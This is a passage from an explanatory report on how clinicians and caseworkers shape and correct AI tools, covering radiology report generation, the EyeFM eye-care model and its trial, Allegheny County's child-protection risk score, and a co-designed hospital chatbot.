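Matching the original report is also a lower standard than it sounds, because a draft can be as good as the original and still contain errors that would make a careful radiologist refuse to sign it. Tanno and colleagues report that in 24.8% of the inpatient and outpatient cases, both the model's report and the radiologist's contained clinically significant errors. In another 22.8% only the model's report did, and in 14.0% only the radiologist's did. These figures add up to at least one such error in 47.6% of the model's reports and 38.8% of the originals.

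Later systems still make serious mistakes. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), one radiologist assessed reports on 135 X-rays, chosen to cover a wide range of findings, and two others reviewed the assessments. Only 60.7% of the reports were completely correct, or 89.6% if those with minor omissions are included. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that reduced some kinds of invented content, although errors remained frequent in a test on 22 outside examinations. An earlier review of the same examinations had found the wrong side or location in three reports. Such an error may change only one word, from "right" to "left", so it barely affects a score based on shared wording, and CheXbert's 14 labels don't record the side.

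Tanno and colleagues also tested collaboration between radiologists and the model by having a radiologist revise the model's drafts where they contained errors. In the first version of the study, at least one radiologist considered the revised reports equal or preferable to those written by experts alone in 80% of inpatient cases and 66% of intensive care cases. This threshold is generous, since the rest of the panel could disagree, but the result still supports using the model for first drafts more than letting it report alone.

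The study collected the kind of feedback that the training methods lack. Its first version, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), explains that radiologists looked at the X-ray, marked each error in the report and wrote a replacement. The team used these corrections to evaluate the reports. Each correction could also have supplied a preference pair in which the two texts differed only where a radiologist had found a mistake.

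### Whether a better score means a better report

Besides being easier to scale, a formula always gives the same report the same score. Radiologists are less consistent. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists applied the same definitions to generated reports and chose the same risk category only 55% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.446. Ratings also vary with experience. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found that both trainee and senior radiologists rated original reports above generated ones, but the seniors' preference was stronger. The researchers think seniors may be better at spotting errors. A developer who collected feedback mainly from trainees, whose time is cheaper, might therefore train a model on more lenient judgements.

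But consistency helps only if the formula is right. Radiologists' random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of judgements, whereas a formula that gives too little weight to a certain kind of error does so every time, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards making that error. Suppose one draft misses a collapsed lung but is otherwise perfect, while another describes the lung correctly but leaves out two old, healed rib fractures. A formula that counts errors would score the first draft higher, even though a radiologist would much rather sign the second.

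Better formulas can reduce this problem. *CRIMSON* (2026) argues that error counts can fail to reflect radiologists' preferences because radiologists don't consider all errors equally serious. To test the paper's own measure, three chest specialists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a five-point scale. The measure's rankings of the pairs matched the specialists' more closely than those of any other measure tested, and came close to the specialists' agreement with one another. Six hundred ratings are few enough for a developer to collect before choosing a reward.

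A formula that treats the original report as the truth can't correct the original's mistakes. If the first radiologist overlooked a small tumour and the model spots it, RadCliQ counts the tumour as an invented finding and lowers the reward. Methods that have GPT-4o or another model correct drafts against the original would delete the mention of the tumour. If the share of originals with a significant error is anywhere near the 38.8% reported by Tanno and colleagues, this happens often enough to matter. VALOR's comparison with the image is meant to avoid this problem, but the model that makes the comparison can also be wrong. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray can decide whether the original or the draft is right.

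There is a good case for using substitutes in most of training, where no profession could supply a million verdicts, but a weak one for using them to decide when a model is ready. The automatic grader in the psychiatric study overstated the improvement, and RadVLM's score may also do so. A few radiologists could check this by comparing 100 pairs of reports from before and after reinforcement learning, as Samokhin and colleagues' radiologist did, with the X-rays in view.

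Hospitals that already use AI-drafted reports could collect radiologists' corrections as part of ordinary work. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, radiologists review and edit drafts that are about 95% complete, according to Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. One of them says the tool doubled their efficiency. These edits would need the same filtering as the edits to the discharge summaries, because radiologists also use information from patients' notes that the X-ray doesn't show.

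A small public set of deliberate corrections already exists. For *ReFiSco*, radiologists went through 60 reports line by line, graded the severity of each error and deleted, replaced or added lines to fix it. Sixty reports are too few to train a large model but would be enough for a first check on whether GPT-4o, given the same drafts, makes the corrections a radiologist would make.

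## An eye-care model with a clinician feedback loop

EyeFM, a vision-language model for eye clinics, lets doctors correct it while they work, whereas radiologists' corrections seldom reach the models that draft their reports. In a randomised trial, ophthalmologists who used EyeFM got the diagnosis right much more often than those who did not. The trial provides good evidence about the assistant but very little about its feedback feature.

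Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the international team that developed the model, according to CGTN's *Chinese team advances AI vision model for eye care* (2025). Wu, Qian and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2025.

### How EyeFM learned to read eye images

Ophthalmologists use several kinds of image to examine the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Colour photographs are cheap, but optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section, needs a more expensive machine. EyeFM was trained on 14.5 million images of five kinds: colour photographs, OCT scans, ultra-widefield images, angiograms that show dye moving through the blood vessels, and photographs of the outside of the eye.

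That list comes from *Foundation Models in Diagnosis of Ophthalmic Diseases* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the study, lists two other kinds of scan in place of the last two. EyeFM's instructions for running the code, *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, match Huang and colleagues' list.

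In the first stage of training, which needed no labels from doctors, the developers hid parts of each image and had the model fill them in. To fill in a missing stretch of blood vessel, for example, a model has to learn how vessels usually run. Ten of the 16 image sources were groups of patients in China, and the others came from Thailand, India, the United States, Brazil, France and Spain.

In the second stage, the team connected the image model to a Llama language model and trained the two together on data from four Chinese hospitals, first on images paired with reports and then on questions and answers about images. MedExpress' *Breakthrough results from AI study involving WY ophthalmologists* (2025) reports 400,000 clinical texts. One sample record in the code instructions pairs an angiogram with an ophthalmologist's description of leaking vessels and old laser scars.

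Ophthalmologists' judgement shaped EyeFM's weights before anyone used the model, because it was trained on reports they had written for other purposes. The images came from several continents, but the reports came from four hospitals in one country, so the model may have learned those hospitals' reporting habits.

### What the ophthalmologist gets

EyeFM can draft a structured report on a patient's images and answer typed questions about them. The image model can also estimate the probability of each grade of a disease. In an example from the code instructions, it gives a 75% chance of severe diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes), 12% for the moderate grade and 11% for the most advanced one. Ashraf and colleagues do not describe the screen that doctors used in the trial, so it is unclear how much of this information it showed.

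Developers can also produce a heatmap that shows doctors which areas the model focused on, but not why it reached its conclusion. Huang and colleagues warn that a highlighted area isn't necessarily the cause of the disease.

EyeFM's most useful ability may be detecting from a cheap photograph conditions that doctors normally confirm with OCT, such as diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina. Given only photographs of one affected and one unaffected eye chosen at random, it scores the affected eye higher 88% of the time. A clinic without an OCT machine could use these scores to decide which patients to send to a hospital that has one.

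### What is known about the feedback loop

Ashraf and colleagues describe the loop in one sentence. Clinicians give feedback or corrections while assessing a patient, and these "can be used to refine the system's performance". CGTN calls it a quick loop that makes the model suitable for both specialist hospitals and clinics with few resources.

Neither account identifies the clinicians who gave feedback or gives the number of judgements they made. Both also omit whether the clinicians rewrote reports, ranked them or changed diagnoses, which training method used the results, and whether patients' data left the hospital. Ashraf and colleagues do not compare the model before and after feedback or say whether the team kept it unchanged during the trial. The phrase "can be used" also leaves open whether anyone has trained EyeFM on such feedback.

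The descriptions of how the team built the model do not settle this. Neither of the two training stages that Huang and colleagues describe uses feedback from people working with EyeFM. The EyeFM code instructions have no such step either, though they explain how to fine-tune the image model on a table of images and diagnoses. A hospital could fill that table with its doctors' corrected diagnoses and train on its own computers, so no images would have to leave the hospital. This would change how the model classifies images but would not directly teach it to write better reports.

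Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "human in the loop" in another sense in *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology*. They apply it to a design in which less experienced doctors learn from EyeFM's consistent terms and suggestions as they work, and the model may not change at all.

Several hospitals could train EyeFM on corrections without pooling patients' data by using federated learning. Each hospital trains its own copy of the model and shares only the changes to the weights, which a central computer averages. Qin and colleagues list federated learning among the emerging answers to privacy problems in eye care, but they do not report that EyeFM's feedback loop uses it.

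With federated learning, the hospitals would still have to choose how much weight to give each site's corrections. Suppose a specialist hospital contributes 900 corrections and a rural clinic 100. If every correction counts equally, the clinic has a tenth of the influence on the shared model, which will mostly adapt to the hospital's patients and cameras. The clinic could keep a separate version, but it would have only 100 corrections to train it on. CGTN reports that one loop can suit both places, but that depends on how the developers handle this tradeoff.

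If the model changed during the trial, the published accuracy is an average over several versions, and a hospital that installed the final version might not get the same results. Doctors might also have trained the model on patients from the same clinic where the team was testing it. Freezing the model avoids both problems, but then doctors' feedback during the trial could not have affected the trial's results.

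### Forty-four ophthalmologists in six countries

Before the trial, 44 ophthalmologists from China, India, Malaysia, Denmark, Equatorial Guinea and the United States tried EyeFM in reader studies, which compare how doctors interpret images with and without a tool. Trinoskey reports in *Clinical trial shows "eye care copilot" can improve retinal disease diagnoses* that six of them were at Ohio State University.

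The main gain was in sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the doctor correctly identifies. For diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 86.7%. Out of 100 such patients, the doctors would miss about 25 without the tool and 13 with it. Huang and colleagues report that specificity, the share of unaffected people whom doctors correctly clear, held steady, so the gain did not come from raising more false alarms.

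For diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina, sensitivity from photographs rose from 45.3% to 59.0%. A clinic that relied on photographs and EyeFM would still miss about two cases in five, so EyeFM cannot fully replace the OCT machine.

The doctors also wrote better reports in less time. Huang and colleagues put the average saving at 63.3 seconds per report, although HEP Journals' *Ophthalmic Foundation Models* (2026) attributes that figure to the later trial. At that rate, an ophthalmologist who writes 40 reports a day would save about 42 minutes. AI Consult made visits longer in Nairobi, but it asked clinicians to fill gaps in their notes instead of supplying a draft, as EyeFM does.

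### The trial at one screening centre

According to HEP Journals, EyeFM is the only one of the five eye-care models in Huang and colleagues' review that has been tested in a randomised trial. The trial included 668 patients at a centre in China that screens people at high risk of retinal disease. The researchers randomly assigned eight ophthalmologists to use EyeFM and eight to work as usual.

| Outcome | With EyeFM | Without |
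|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Correct diagnosis from a photograph of macular disease needing referral | 85.9% | 57.5% |
| Median score for standardised reports | 37 | 33 |
| Patients who followed self-care advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

With the tool, about 17 more patients in every 100 got a correct diagnosis, and the share of wrong diagnoses fell by about two-thirds. The difference was largest for disease of the macula, the central part of the retina, in cases that doctors would usually confirm with OCT. That fits the reader studies, where EyeFM also helped doctors get more information from a photograph.

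The number of patients makes the result look more precise than it is. Each ophthalmologist saw about 42 patients on average, and one doctor's patients tend to have similar results because the same person judged them all. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per doctor, and ρ measures how alike the results of one doctor's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different doctors' patients) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.05, and 668 patients provide only as much information as 219 unrelated ones. Ignoring this similarity gives an improvement in diagnosis of between about 11 and 22 points. Accounting for it, and for the small number of doctors (16), widens the range to roughly 6 to 27. The tool almost certainly helped at this centre, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

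The report score is weaker evidence. Ashraf and colleagues do not give the scale's maximum, so it is hard to know how much a four-point rise matters. We would also expect reports to become more standardized when a program drafts them in a standard format.

### Who did not know which group was which

Ashraf and colleagues call the trial double-masked without explaining who was masked. The ophthalmologists were almost certainly not, because they would have known whether they had an AI assistant. In a registry entry for another trial of AI in eye care, reproduced by MedPath, "double" means that the patients and outcome assessors are masked. The EyeFM trial probably used the word the same way.

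Masking the assessors matters most here because a panel of experts settled the correct diagnosis for each patient, and experts who knew which doctors had used EyeFM might have been more lenient with them in close cases. Because a fuller report does not make a wrong diagnosis correct, the comparison also avoids a weakness of the Nairobi studies, where physicians judged care from notes that the tool had helped to complete.

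Masking patients and assessors does not stop the doctors from behaving differently. An ophthalmologist trying a new tool may look at each image more carefully, and one who knows she is in the comparison group may try harder or lose interest. These effects could have changed the result by a few points but are unlikely to explain a 17-point gap.

### Why patients followed the advice more often

Patients in both groups were equally satisfied with the screening, but those whose doctors used EyeFM were more likely to follow the advice. If patients did not know about the tool, they cannot have followed the advice because a computer was involved. Clearer reports may have persuaded some of them.

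But the tool also changed which patients received which advice. If doctors with EyeFM recognised more cases of serious disease, more of their patients had a pressing reason to see a specialist. The patients advised to go would then differ between the two groups, so comparing how many went would not be a fair test of how persuasive the advice was.

Most patients in both groups still did not follow a referral. If doctors using the tool correctly referred 92 out of 100 people who needed a specialist, and 33.7% of those went, 31 would be seen, compared with 16 in the other group. That would still leave 69 of the 100 without specialist care. A screening centre might help more of them by booking the appointment on the spot than by improving the model further.

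### Other clinics and later years

Ashraf and colleagues point out that the trial covered one centre, mostly middle-aged patients and common retinal diseases. The trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight. The Nairobi trial followed patients for two weeks, but diabetic retinopathy can take years to damage vision, so a comparable test of EyeFM would need to last much longer.

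The high-risk population may also have made the tool look more useful than it would be elsewhere. After the trial, the researchers found that EyeFM was better than ophthalmologists at detecting abnormalities but worse at confirming that an eye was normal, so its benefit should shrink where most eyes are healthy.

Suppose doctors are right about 95% of healthy eyes with or without the tool, and the tool raises their accuracy on diseased eyes from 65% to 90%. In a clinic where 60% of patients have a disease, their overall accuracy rises from 77% to 92%, close to what the trial found. In a clinic where 10% do, it rises from 92% to 94.5%. The tool works equally well in both clinics, but the gain is smaller in the second because there are far fewer missed cases for it to catch.

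Sayoko Moroi, a co-author who directs Ohio State's eye institute, told Trinoskey that the plan is to put retinal cameras in primary and specialty care clinics. Patients there will often be at lower risk than those in the trial, but many would otherwise have no eye examination at all. For them, the fair comparison is with no screening, a comparison the trial did not make.

### Separating the feedback from the assistant

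Like the Nairobi studies, the trial did not compare versions with and without clinicians' feedback, so it cannot show how much of the 17-point gain, if any, came from that feedback. Ashraf and colleagues also report strong acceptance among clinicians in surveys after deployment, but those surveys, too, assessed the assistant as a whole.

Feedback could plausibly make a model like this worse. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, an unaided doctor does so 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 30 images out of 100. The doctor will be right about 7.5 of those and the model about 22.5. If the doctor corrected the model every time they disagreed, three-quarters of her corrections would be wrong, and training on them would teach the model her mistakes.

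Real users are unlikely to overrule the model that often. The doctors with EyeFM were much more accurate than those without it, which suggests they often accepted its advice. Even so, developers should check corrections before training on them. Since ophthalmologists were better at recognising normal eyes, their most reliable corrections may be those that remove false positives. When a doctor removes a finding the model classified as serious, a second specialist could look at the image, or the clinic could order an OCT scan.

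Researchers could test the effect of the feedback directly, without new patients, by using the trial's images from 668 people, whose diagnoses were settled by experts. They would run two copies of EyeFM on the images, one saved before any clinician feedback and one trained on it, provided that neither had trained on those patients. The comparison would depend only on the patients for whom the two copies gave different answers. If the later copy were right about 30 patients that the earlier one got wrong, and wrong about 15 that the earlier one got right, accuracy would have risen by 2.2 points. If the two copies were in fact equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

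This would measure only the model. To find out whether feedback also makes doctors more accurate or more willing to use the tool, the researchers would have to give some ophthalmologists the earlier copy and others the later one, without telling them which they had. The doctors could be masked here too, since both groups would see an assistant on the screen.

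## A child-protection score and the workers who corrected it

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have been overruling a model's advice since August 2016, and researchers have studied their corrections much more closely than those of EyeFM's users. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, hotline staff called screeners recommend whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, gives them a score from 1 to 20.

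### What the score predicts

The score estimates the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the model uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and the child's birth record. It does not use race. If a family has several children, the screener sees only the highest score. The first version, in use until late 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two scores.

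A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and forms a view before running the tool. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. For a low score in a family with no young children, the screen shows a recommendation not to investigate, which staff can ignore without approval. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

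### Who had a say in the design

The county invited proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists community engagement, an independent ethical review and outside evaluations, but no role for screeners in the design. A consulting firm studied how screeners experienced the tool, but its report came out in January 2018, well after the launch.

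Screeners' role in designing the model was closer to consultation than to co-design. They wanted the score to reflect what the caller was alleging, and in 2018 the developers added broad categories such as "neglect" and "caregiver substance abuse" to the model. This one change is the clearest sign of screeners' influence in Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues' *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county deliberately told screeners little about how the model worked because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

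### Seventeen months of faulty scores

From the launch until the end of 2017, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 reports, which the county calls referrals.

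Staff investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of the marked referrals that the correct score would not have marked. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, since more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

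Staff caught many errors but still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly marked. The recalculated scores may slightly overstate how well staff did, because some scores used details that had changed after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault.

They suggest that staff could catch errors because they still had the original records and had learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without one. If the county's experienced screeners leave, a similar fault might therefore do more harm.

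### What screeners heard on the phone

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours in the county's office in 2021, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. By then the scores were correct, but staff still had information that the model lacked. In one case the score seemed high because of the father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller described a visiting relative who raised concerns, and the county investigated.

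Screeners also asked why a family had so many earlier reports. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and every report can raise the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who said a ten-year-old prison record had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

Staff had little idea how the model weighed such facts. They guessed scores in advance as a game, or ran the tool with and without a relative to see what changed. Some of their guesses were wrong. For example, they thought larger families always scored higher, but having more children lowered the score.

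The workers also felt pressure to agree with the score. In monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and some staff said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but a researcher watched her change one from "don't investigate" to "investigate".

Staff had to write down their reasons for overriding a mandatory investigation, partly so that the developers could learn about errors. But several said they either got no reply or got an explanation of why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Some had stopped commenting. At Penda in Nairobi, by contrast, clinicians' complaints led to new alert thresholds.

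### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone, investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. The county later told them of errors in their data and supplied a corrected set, which they used in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected shares of children whose families the county investigated, and the shares it would have investigated by following the score alone.

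| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap under the score alone is more than twice the gap under workers who used it. The comparison is slightly uneven, because using the score alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated 47%. But even a much stricter rule, investigating only children marked mandatory, would have left a gap of 11.7 points.

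The corrected data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, decisions based on the score alone were right for 51.0% of children, and workers' decisions were right for 46.5%. In the second, the workers were ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. Their measure also doesn't quite match what screeners are trying to predict, because it counts an investigation as right if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the family again.

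Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool. Across 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, they found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations, which had been 10.9 points, by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6.0 points, among the highest-risk referrals, where investigation is usually the default. The gap across all referrals grew again in later years, but the improvement in the highest-risk group lasted.

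One team credits the workers and the other the tool, but their findings are compatible because they made different comparisons. Workers with the tool had a smaller gap than the score alone would have produced, and a smaller gap than workers had without the tool. Both results favour using workers and the tool together, although the second is weaker because other changes in the county could have contributed and the table shows a drop of only 0.7 points.

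A smaller gap isn't automatically fairer, because the two groups of children may have different needs. Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared Black and white children with the same estimated risk of entering foster care if left at home. The gap between these children fell too, from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But using this estimate means treating foster care as a sign of maltreatment, and officials and judges can be biased in deciding who enters it.

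### The county's case and the objections

One argument for the tool is that the county holds hundreds of items of data on a family, more than a screener can weigh with a caller on the line. Before 2016, staff had little guidance on using the data and almost never learned how a case turned out, so they had little chance to improve. Among 29 screeners who worked both with and without the tool, racial gaps varied less from one screener to the next once they had it. Some staff agreed that decisions had become more consistent, and one thought the score helped offset her own biases about things like a dirty house.

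The developers also argue that the tool finds children whom staff used to miss. After its introduction, the share of referrals that the county declined to investigate but in which a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. But in the highest-risk group, more investigations ended without a child entering care. Rittenhouse and colleagues think these families may have benefited from other services. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which makes outside studies more valuable.

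The county commissioned an impact evaluation from Stanford University. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises it, reporting fewer repeat reports and fewer removals within six months. But the evaluation compares 2015–16 with a period from October 2019 to March 2021, when the pandemic disrupted both families' lives and the county's work. *Better Together?* (2025) avoids that problem by reporting on a randomised experiment with a similar score in Colorado. It found that giving workers access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children in the Colorado system were Black, while about half of referrals in Allegheny involved Black children.

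Families' advocates object to the data as well as the results. A parent who uses public mental health care leaves a record that the model can count, while one who pays a private therapist may not. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union analysed the tool in 2023 and found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. An investigation can be frightening even if it finds nothing, and a parent can't correct a score that only hotline staff see. Critics also fear that a county short of money might one day rely on the score alone. Allegheny's leaders say they never use it that way, and the hypothetical gap of 17.9 points is a good reason to keep staff involved in the decision.

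The field studies of screeners describe the tool as it was between 2016 and 2021. The county stopped using public-benefit records as an input in 2018 and introduced a third version of the model in 2019. In October 2026, the county still described the tool as in use. Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California dropped plans for one, partly over concerns about race.

### Removal in two years or danger today

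Many of the staff's disagreements with the score were about what it should predict. Screeners mostly asked whether a child was safe now. The developers chose a two-year horizon to add a longer-term view that screeners tended to neglect. Some staff found this useful when they were undecided, but others thought it had little to do with their decision.

One screener objected that the county's involvement itself makes removal more likely, since "we're the only ones that can remove the children". A model trained on removals learns partly which children are in danger and partly which families the county and the courts tend to separate. The county's descriptions of the score blur this distinction. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page said the score predicted "future involvement in child welfare". The current page says it estimates the likelihood of "experiencing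 harm within two years", although a 2024 statement by the department still describes the predicted outcome as removal by a judge.

Suppose a 15-year-old keeps missing school and her score is 19 because of her parents' records. The screener finds no danger at home and the supervisor overrides the score. Eighteen months later a judge places the girl in foster care. The prediction was correct, and the staff may also have been right that she was safe on the day of the call. Retraining the model on the override would move it towards predicting present danger, while retraining it on the removal would mean treating the override as a mistake. Developers can't choose between the two just by collecting more data, because someone has to decide what the score is for.

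### Why an override is a poor training label

An override can therefore mean that the model was wrong, that the worker was wrong, or that the model was predicting something different from what the worker was judging. Agreement is ambiguous too, since some staff followed the score only to avoid trouble. None of the studies describes the county training its model on overrides, but two invented examples show what could happen if it did.

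In the first case, the tool flags 100 families because each has a long history of reports. In 60 of them, separated parents keep reporting each other, and three children are in danger. In the other 40 families, 20 children are in danger. The model's inputs look the same for all 100. But screeners have spoken to the callers, and staff override 50 of the 60 flags on the separated parents and none of the other 40.

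If the developers retrain the model to predict these decisions from the old inputs, it learns only that staff investigate half of such families, and it lowers every score, including those of the 40 families staff took seriously. But if screeners also record whether a custody dispute lies behind the report, the model has the fact that staff acted on and can learn to flag only the 40. The county would then find 20 of the 23 children in danger with 40 investigations instead of 100.

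In the second example, the tool flags 100 families in each of two neighbourhoods, one mostly white and the other mostly Black. Thirty children are in danger in each. The staff have no information that the model lacks, but they give white families the benefit of the doubt more often, and override 60 flags in the white neighbourhood and 40 in the Black one. Retrained on these decisions, the model predicts a 40% chance of investigation in the white neighbourhood and 60% in the Black one. Race is not an input, but the neighbourhood stands in for it. If the tool flags every family above 50%, it flags everyone in the Black neighbourhood and no one in the white one. The difference between the neighbourhoods grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and the tool misses all 30 children in danger in the white one.

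Agreement with the staff rises from 50% with the old model to 90% with the new one in the first example, and from 50% to 60% in the second. A developer who checked only agreement would approve both new models.

To tell such cases apart, the county would need evidence that doesn't depend on the original decision. Experienced screeners who haven't seen the score or the outcome could review a sample of calls, including some where staff followed the score. Hospital records of injuries could also help, since they don't depend on whether the county investigated.

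The written reasons for overrides would also be useful if staff believed someone read them. A wrong record needs correcting at its source, and a missing fact may justify a new input, like the allegation categories added in 2018. An objection to the two-year horizon should go to the officials who decide what the score predicts.

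## Does involving practitioners improve reliability and adoption?

Allegheny's screeners had to work with a score others had designed, while New Jersey's defenders helped decide what their tool would do. The table compares all seven cases. The effect of involvement counts as isolated only if researchers compared a tool practitioners had shaped with a similar one built without them.

| Case | Who took part, and when | Route | What researchers measured | Was involvement isolated? |
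|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender interviews | 17 people with defence experience, before any design work | Specification | Stated wishes and worries | No, there was no tool to test |
| New Jersey brief search | Experienced defenders, before and during development | Specification, test data, weights | Search accuracy | Partly: the team tested models with and without training on defenders' marks |
| Body-camera video | Defenders, in interviews and a vendor's listening sessions; retired judges and police monitors, as labellers for a separate model | Specification and interface; weights in the separate model | Accuracy; companies' claims of time saved | No |
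| Nairobi clinics | Clinicians and Penda's quality team, before and after launch | Specification, interface and prompts | Errors in notes, response to alerts, treatment failure | No |
| Chest X-ray reports | Six radiologists, about three years before training; others, as judges of finished reports | Weights, through a formula; test data | Automatic scores, radiologists' preferences | No |
| EyeFM | Ophthalmologists, through old reports and through corrections during use | Weights, through the reports; use of the corrections unclear | Correct diagnoses and referrals, patients' follow-through | No |
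| Allegheny child protection | Screeners and supervisors, mostly after launch | Specification, in one documented change | Investigations, racial gaps | Only for overruling the score, not for design |

Practitioners influenced the specification in five of the seven cases. In four of the seven, developers trained a model on practitioners' judgements, but the radiologists and ophthalmologists had produced their ratings and reports for other purposes. Only the New Jersey team measured the effect of practitioners' feedback, and only on a model's ability to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

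### A hospital chatbot with more than 200 co-designers

Two Chinese teams with some members in common published randomised trials of co-designed medical chatbots in January 2026. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, which interviews hospital patients by voice or text before they see a specialist. It then gives the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist usually starts with very little information.

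PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI. The co-designers included 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces. They tried to provoke harmful or biased answers from early versions, and the team rewrote the instructions in response. The team also used the co-designers' feedback to set the interview length at eight to ten exchanges.

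The trial covered 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals. Some patients used PreA alone, some used it with a helper, and the rest did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it. Having a helper made no significant difference.

Doctors also spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds for the control group's. Including this reading time, their total time per patient fell by about 24%. Patients' total time rose from 4.4 minutes to about 6.7 because the interview with PreA took three and a half minutes.

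Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. But the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, points out that almost any structured report would be rated higher than that. Patients, who knew which group they were in, rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it.

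The trial provides little evidence about adoption, because the researchers asked patients to use PreA and showed its report to the doctor. At the end of their shifts, 65% of the specialists called PreA useful for clinical decisions and 54% said it reduced their workload, but they were rating a tool they had been asked to try.

The evidence on reliability is also indirect. Reviewers rated PreA's reports above the doctors' own notes, but more than a quarter of the notes they compared had no diagnosis. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that doctors recorded. They take this as a sign that doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it also means they detected no improvement in doctors' decisions.

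### Co-design and local recordings

The trial compared a co-designed chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show what co-design contributed. Tao and colleagues base their claim about co-design on an earlier simulation, in which they tested PreA against a version tuned on local data.

The researchers recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and community health centres in the same 11 provinces. Local members of the co-design team corrected the transcripts, and the researchers fine-tuned PreA on them. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients that the team had not used in development. Experts graded the resulting reports on a five-point scale without knowing which version had produced them.

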